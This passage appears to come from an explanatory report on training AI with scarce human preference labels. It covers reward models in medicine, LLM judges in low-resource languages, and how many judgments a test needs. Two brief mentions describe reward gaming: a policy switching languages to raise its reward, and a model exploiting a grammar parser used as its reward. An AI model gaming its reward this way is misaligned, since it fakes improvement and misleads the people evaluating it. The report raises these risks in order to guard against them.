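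A safety filter with one cutoff would therefore let through more harmful text in some languages. In reward learning, the shift cancels out if every answer to a prompt is in the same language, because only the gap between two rewards matters. But a policy that can switch languages could raise its reward by switching, so a project should check the language of each answer separately.

The language of the prompt also matters in building training pairs. *CroCo* paired good answers with worse ones in another language, and got the best results when the prompt was in the good answer's language. Writing the prompt in the worse answer's language lowered scores by up to 4.7 points in French. With that setup, training partly rewards the model for replying in the wrong language.

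### Reward models in medicine

A reward model that has learned to recognize good chat answers may miss what makes a medical answer dangerous. For *ProMedical* (Geng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), licensed physicians judged answers to 795 medical prompts against written criteria. They agreed closely (κ = 0.88, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The table shows how often different models picked the answer the physicians preferred. The overall ranking puts safety first, so an answer with more safety violations always ranks below one with fewer.

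| Model | Medical content | Extra qualities, such as empathy | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General reward model, 8 billion parameters | 79% | 82% | 60% | 59% |
| Medical reward model, 3 billion | 77% | 73% | 53% | 51% |
| GPT-5 as judge | 92% | 92% | 77% | 76% |
| ProMedical's reward model, 8 billion | 90% | 92% | 87% | 87% |

The general model transferred fairly well to medical content but was only slightly better than chance on safety. The older medical model did no better, so training on medical text was not enough. ProMedical's own model had an advantage because its training data came from the same process as the test.

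That process used physicians' time sparingly because the experts mostly corrected criteria, and each correction could affect many labels. Gemini 3 Pro drafted criteria for each prompt, and medical professionals corrected the drafts in batches of 500. The corrected criteria served as examples for the next batch, until 96% of the drafts passed review. GPT-4.1 then applied the criteria to produce the labels, which matched the experts' 93% of the time. The resulting dataset had about 50,000 items, and a policy trained on the resulting reward improved by about 22% on both accuracy and safety.

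A project at a Chinese hospital went less well. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care*, used more than 8,000 treatment records to train a model that recommends fertility treatment. The model first learned to imitate the records. Reinforcement learning then raised its average accuracy on the main treatment decisions from 76.7% to 77.1%. But when doctors reviewed 100 cases without knowing where each plan came from, they picked the plan from the model trained only by imitation as best 51% of the time, the reinforcement-learning model's plan 26% of the time, and the original doctors' plan 23% of the time.

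The reviewers found the reinforcement-learning model's reasoning less clear and its plans less practical, though it made up fewer facts. The automatic scores measured agreement with the records, which is a poor measure of clarity or practicality. DPO did even worse on one task, where the share of initial diagnoses that at least partly matched the record fell from 87% to 41%.

Some medical projects try to use fewer expert labels by treating a reference answer as preferred to whatever the model writes. *Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (2026) found that this mostly teaches style. Medical reference answers tend to be short and structured, so the model learned to copy their length. It got better at telling preferred answers from rejected ones but did not become more accurate about the patient.

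### LLM judges in low-resource languages

An LLM judge is most tempting where speakers of a language are hardest to find, but it may know that language poorly. In *PRIMEAPE*, the five best judges agreed with human annotators at a κ of only 0.28, equivalent to 64% agreement for an even choice between two answers. By the formula for correcting a judge with human labels, such a judge would save about 8% of those labels. In *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), a judge reached a κ of 0.63 to 0.66 with native speakers of English, Korean and Chinese, which would save about 40% of the labels. However, only one volunteer per language checked the judge, on roughly 100 samples each.

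Language alone doesn't explain the difference. The judges in *PRIMEAPE* agreed with people more in Hindi than in any other language, including English. They also called far fewer ties than people did. Annotators differed among themselves too. When judging which answer sounded more natural, they called a tie in 95% of French pairs and 2.5% of Hindi ones. There were 15 annotators for seven languages, so such gaps may reflect the habits of one or two people. The newest judge tested was GPT-5, so current models may do better.

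Adding judges did not help. A majority vote of the five best did slightly worse than the best single judge. The five agreed with one another more than with people, and when one was wrong, another was also wrong 69% of the time.

Studies of smaller languages suggest that judges do better on some qualities than on others. For Bashkir, judges' scores for grammar and coherence correlated with native speakers' scores at 0.33 to 0.46. The correlation for correct use of the language was 0.16, which could be due to chance. In *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), native speakers of ten African languages and GPT-5.2 scored the same 100 teaching examples. The speakers usually gave higher scores, and the gap was smallest for coherence and naturalness. Scores differed more for Yoruba and Zulu than for languages such as Amharic and Somali.

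An LLM judge can be consistent and still be wrong. *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) had an LLM judge mark passages in AI-generated stories for five African communities. The overlap between repeated runs was 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the judge's exact overlap with the passages people had marked was 0.08 for Hausa and 0.07 for isiXhosa.

*M-GATE* (2026) is an exception. The average score of its three judges correlated at 0.78 with the average of three people, and agreement was no weaker for low-resource languages. But the judges read only a translation back into English, which can show whether the meaning survived but may hide clumsy or unnatural phrasing.

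Many researchers use LLM judges without checking them in the languages concerned. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveyed 33 papers that used them in multilingual or low-resource settings. Eight did not compare the judge with human or known answers, and three of those eight used it on output in low-resource languages. Others checked the judge only on English data. None of the 33 covered an Indigenous American or Pacific Island language.

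### How many judgments a test needs

If no judge can be trusted, people have to test the finished system as well as train it. Suppose the new model's true win rate over the old one is 50% plus δ. Lee gives the number of judgments needed to detect the difference as

$$n \approx \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{\text{power}})^2}{4\delta^2}$$

where α is the accepted risk of a false alarm, power is the chance of detecting a real difference, and each z is the matching point on the standard bell curve. For a 5% risk and 80% power, this comes to 1.96/δ². (The rule of thumb of 2.63/δ² is for 90% power.) A true win rate of 55% therefore takes about 785 judgments, and 52% takes about 4,900. At *PRIMEAPE*'s 5 dollars each, those tests would cost about 3,900 and 24,500 dollars.

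The counts leave out ties. In *PRIMEAPE*, 14% of overall verdicts were ties, and at that rate it would take about 910 comparisons to get 785 answers that aren't ties. A test that finds no significant difference may have been too small, so its result isn't evidence that two models are equally good.

The judgments must also be independent, which is difficult with only a few speakers. Suppose the new model wins 55% of the time on average across all speakers, but individual speakers' win rates have a standard deviation of 1.8 points. One speaker could not match 785 independent judgments however many pairs they judged, because their taste alone would introduce as much uncertainty as the sampling error in those 785. Twenty speakers who each judge 40 pairs would make a much better test than one speaker who judges 800.

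A narrower test needs fewer judgments if the models differ more consistently on it. Lee compared votes on Chatbot Arena, where visitors can ask anything, with a benchmark that uses fixed prompts. For the same pairs of models, win rates varied about 1.5 times as much from prompt to prompt on the Arena as on the benchmark. A legal project could test only contract summaries, for example, but the result would not show how the models compare on other legal work.

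### A budget of 500 judgments

Suppose a project can collect 500 comparisons in total and its raters agree 70% of the time. If all disagreement is random error, each rater is wrong on about 18% of pairs, and the error multiplier makes a label worth 0.4 of a perfect one. The table compares different ways of splitting the 500 comparisons between training and testing. The last column gives the win rate that perfect raters would record.

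| Training labels | Worth in perfect labels | Test labels | Win rate the test can detect | With perfect raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 160 | 100 | 64% | 72% |
| 300 | 120 | 200 | 60% | 66% |
| 250 | 100 | 250 | 59% | 64% |
| 100 | 40 | 400 | 57% | 61% |
| 0 | 0 | 500 | 56% | 60% |

An even split is reasonable because the last training labels add little. When Galatolo and Beloucif trained probes on different numbers of labels, the resulting model won or tied against its starting version about 77% of the time with 250 labels and 81% with 500. The test pairs should use different prompts from the training pairs, and nobody should look at them until the model is finished.

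Training a full reward model on 250 labels makes little sense, since Gao's reward models learned hardly anything from fewer than 2,000. A rubric or a probe is more realistic. In medicine or law, a rubric is the better first attempt because experts can often name the standards and correct a bad criterion. The project could draft one from about 70 comparisons and check it on the other 180. With these raters, even a perfect judge would match only 82% of the labels. A judge that matches more than about 57% of the 180 is better than guessing, but one that barely exceeds that is too weak to train on.

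If the judge fails this check, the project can fit a probe to the same 250 labels. A probe may suit a small language or community better because the model doesn't have to put the preference into words. However, the probe still depends on how well the model processes the language. When Galatolo and Beloucif used probes to classify posts in African languages as positive or negative, accuracy was above 70% for most languages but only 58% to 60% for Amharic.

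Many of a probe's labels will be wrong, so training should allow for errors. Galatolo and Beloucif compared a small model trained with DPO on probe labels to one trained on 50,000 original labels. With ordinary DPO, the model trained on probe labels lost 63% of the comparisons. When they set DPO to assume that 40% of the labels were wrong, it lost 33%, and many of the losses became ties.

Galatolo and Beloucif's five DPO models, trained with probes that used 500 labels, won between 57% and 79% of comparisons with their starting versions once ties were removed. A test with 250 judgments would almost certainly detect the largest of these gains, but it would have less than an even chance of detecting the smallest, where 30% of comparisons were ties. A project with 250 test judgments should therefore expect to confirm only a large improvement.

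### Better uses of the same hours

Comparisons help most when the model sometimes writes a good answer and experts can recognise it. If both answers give the wrong diagnosis, choosing between them doesn't supply the right one, but correcting one does. *MedLLM* (2026) tried DPO on a medical model with only 0.1 billion parameters. Training made the model much more confident in the right answers it could already tell from wrong ones, but its accuracy hardly changed. In such cases, experts should write or correct answers for the model to imitate. The fertility project already had thousands of such demonstrations in its records, and its doctors preferred the model trained only on those.

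Written rules are better for problems that are rare but serious. In *PRIMEAPE*, annotators called 95% of safety comparisons ties. At that rate, only about 14 of 250 training comparisons would provide any information about safety. A doctor can write down in a minute that an answer must never recommend a certain drug during pregnancy. ProMedical treats such rules as vetoes, so good writing can't make up for breaking one.

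Sometimes a program can apply the rule. *SAGA* (2026) trains a language model to write better Icelandic by using a grammar parser to choose between its own outputs. To discourage the model from exploiting the parser, the reward also includes a measure of vocabulary variety, and training uses only pairs with a large enough gap in reward. Tests with a second parser and native speakers confirmed that the writing had improved. The method needs no human preference labels for training, so speakers can spend their time on testing.

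Prompting takes the fewest hours to try, and a project should try it before collecting any training labels. It may not help. Adding clinical guidance to the fertility model's prompt lowered its average accuracy from 76.7% to 75.0%. But prompting needs no training labels, so all 500 judgments could go into the test, which would then detect a win rate as low as 56%, instead of 59%.
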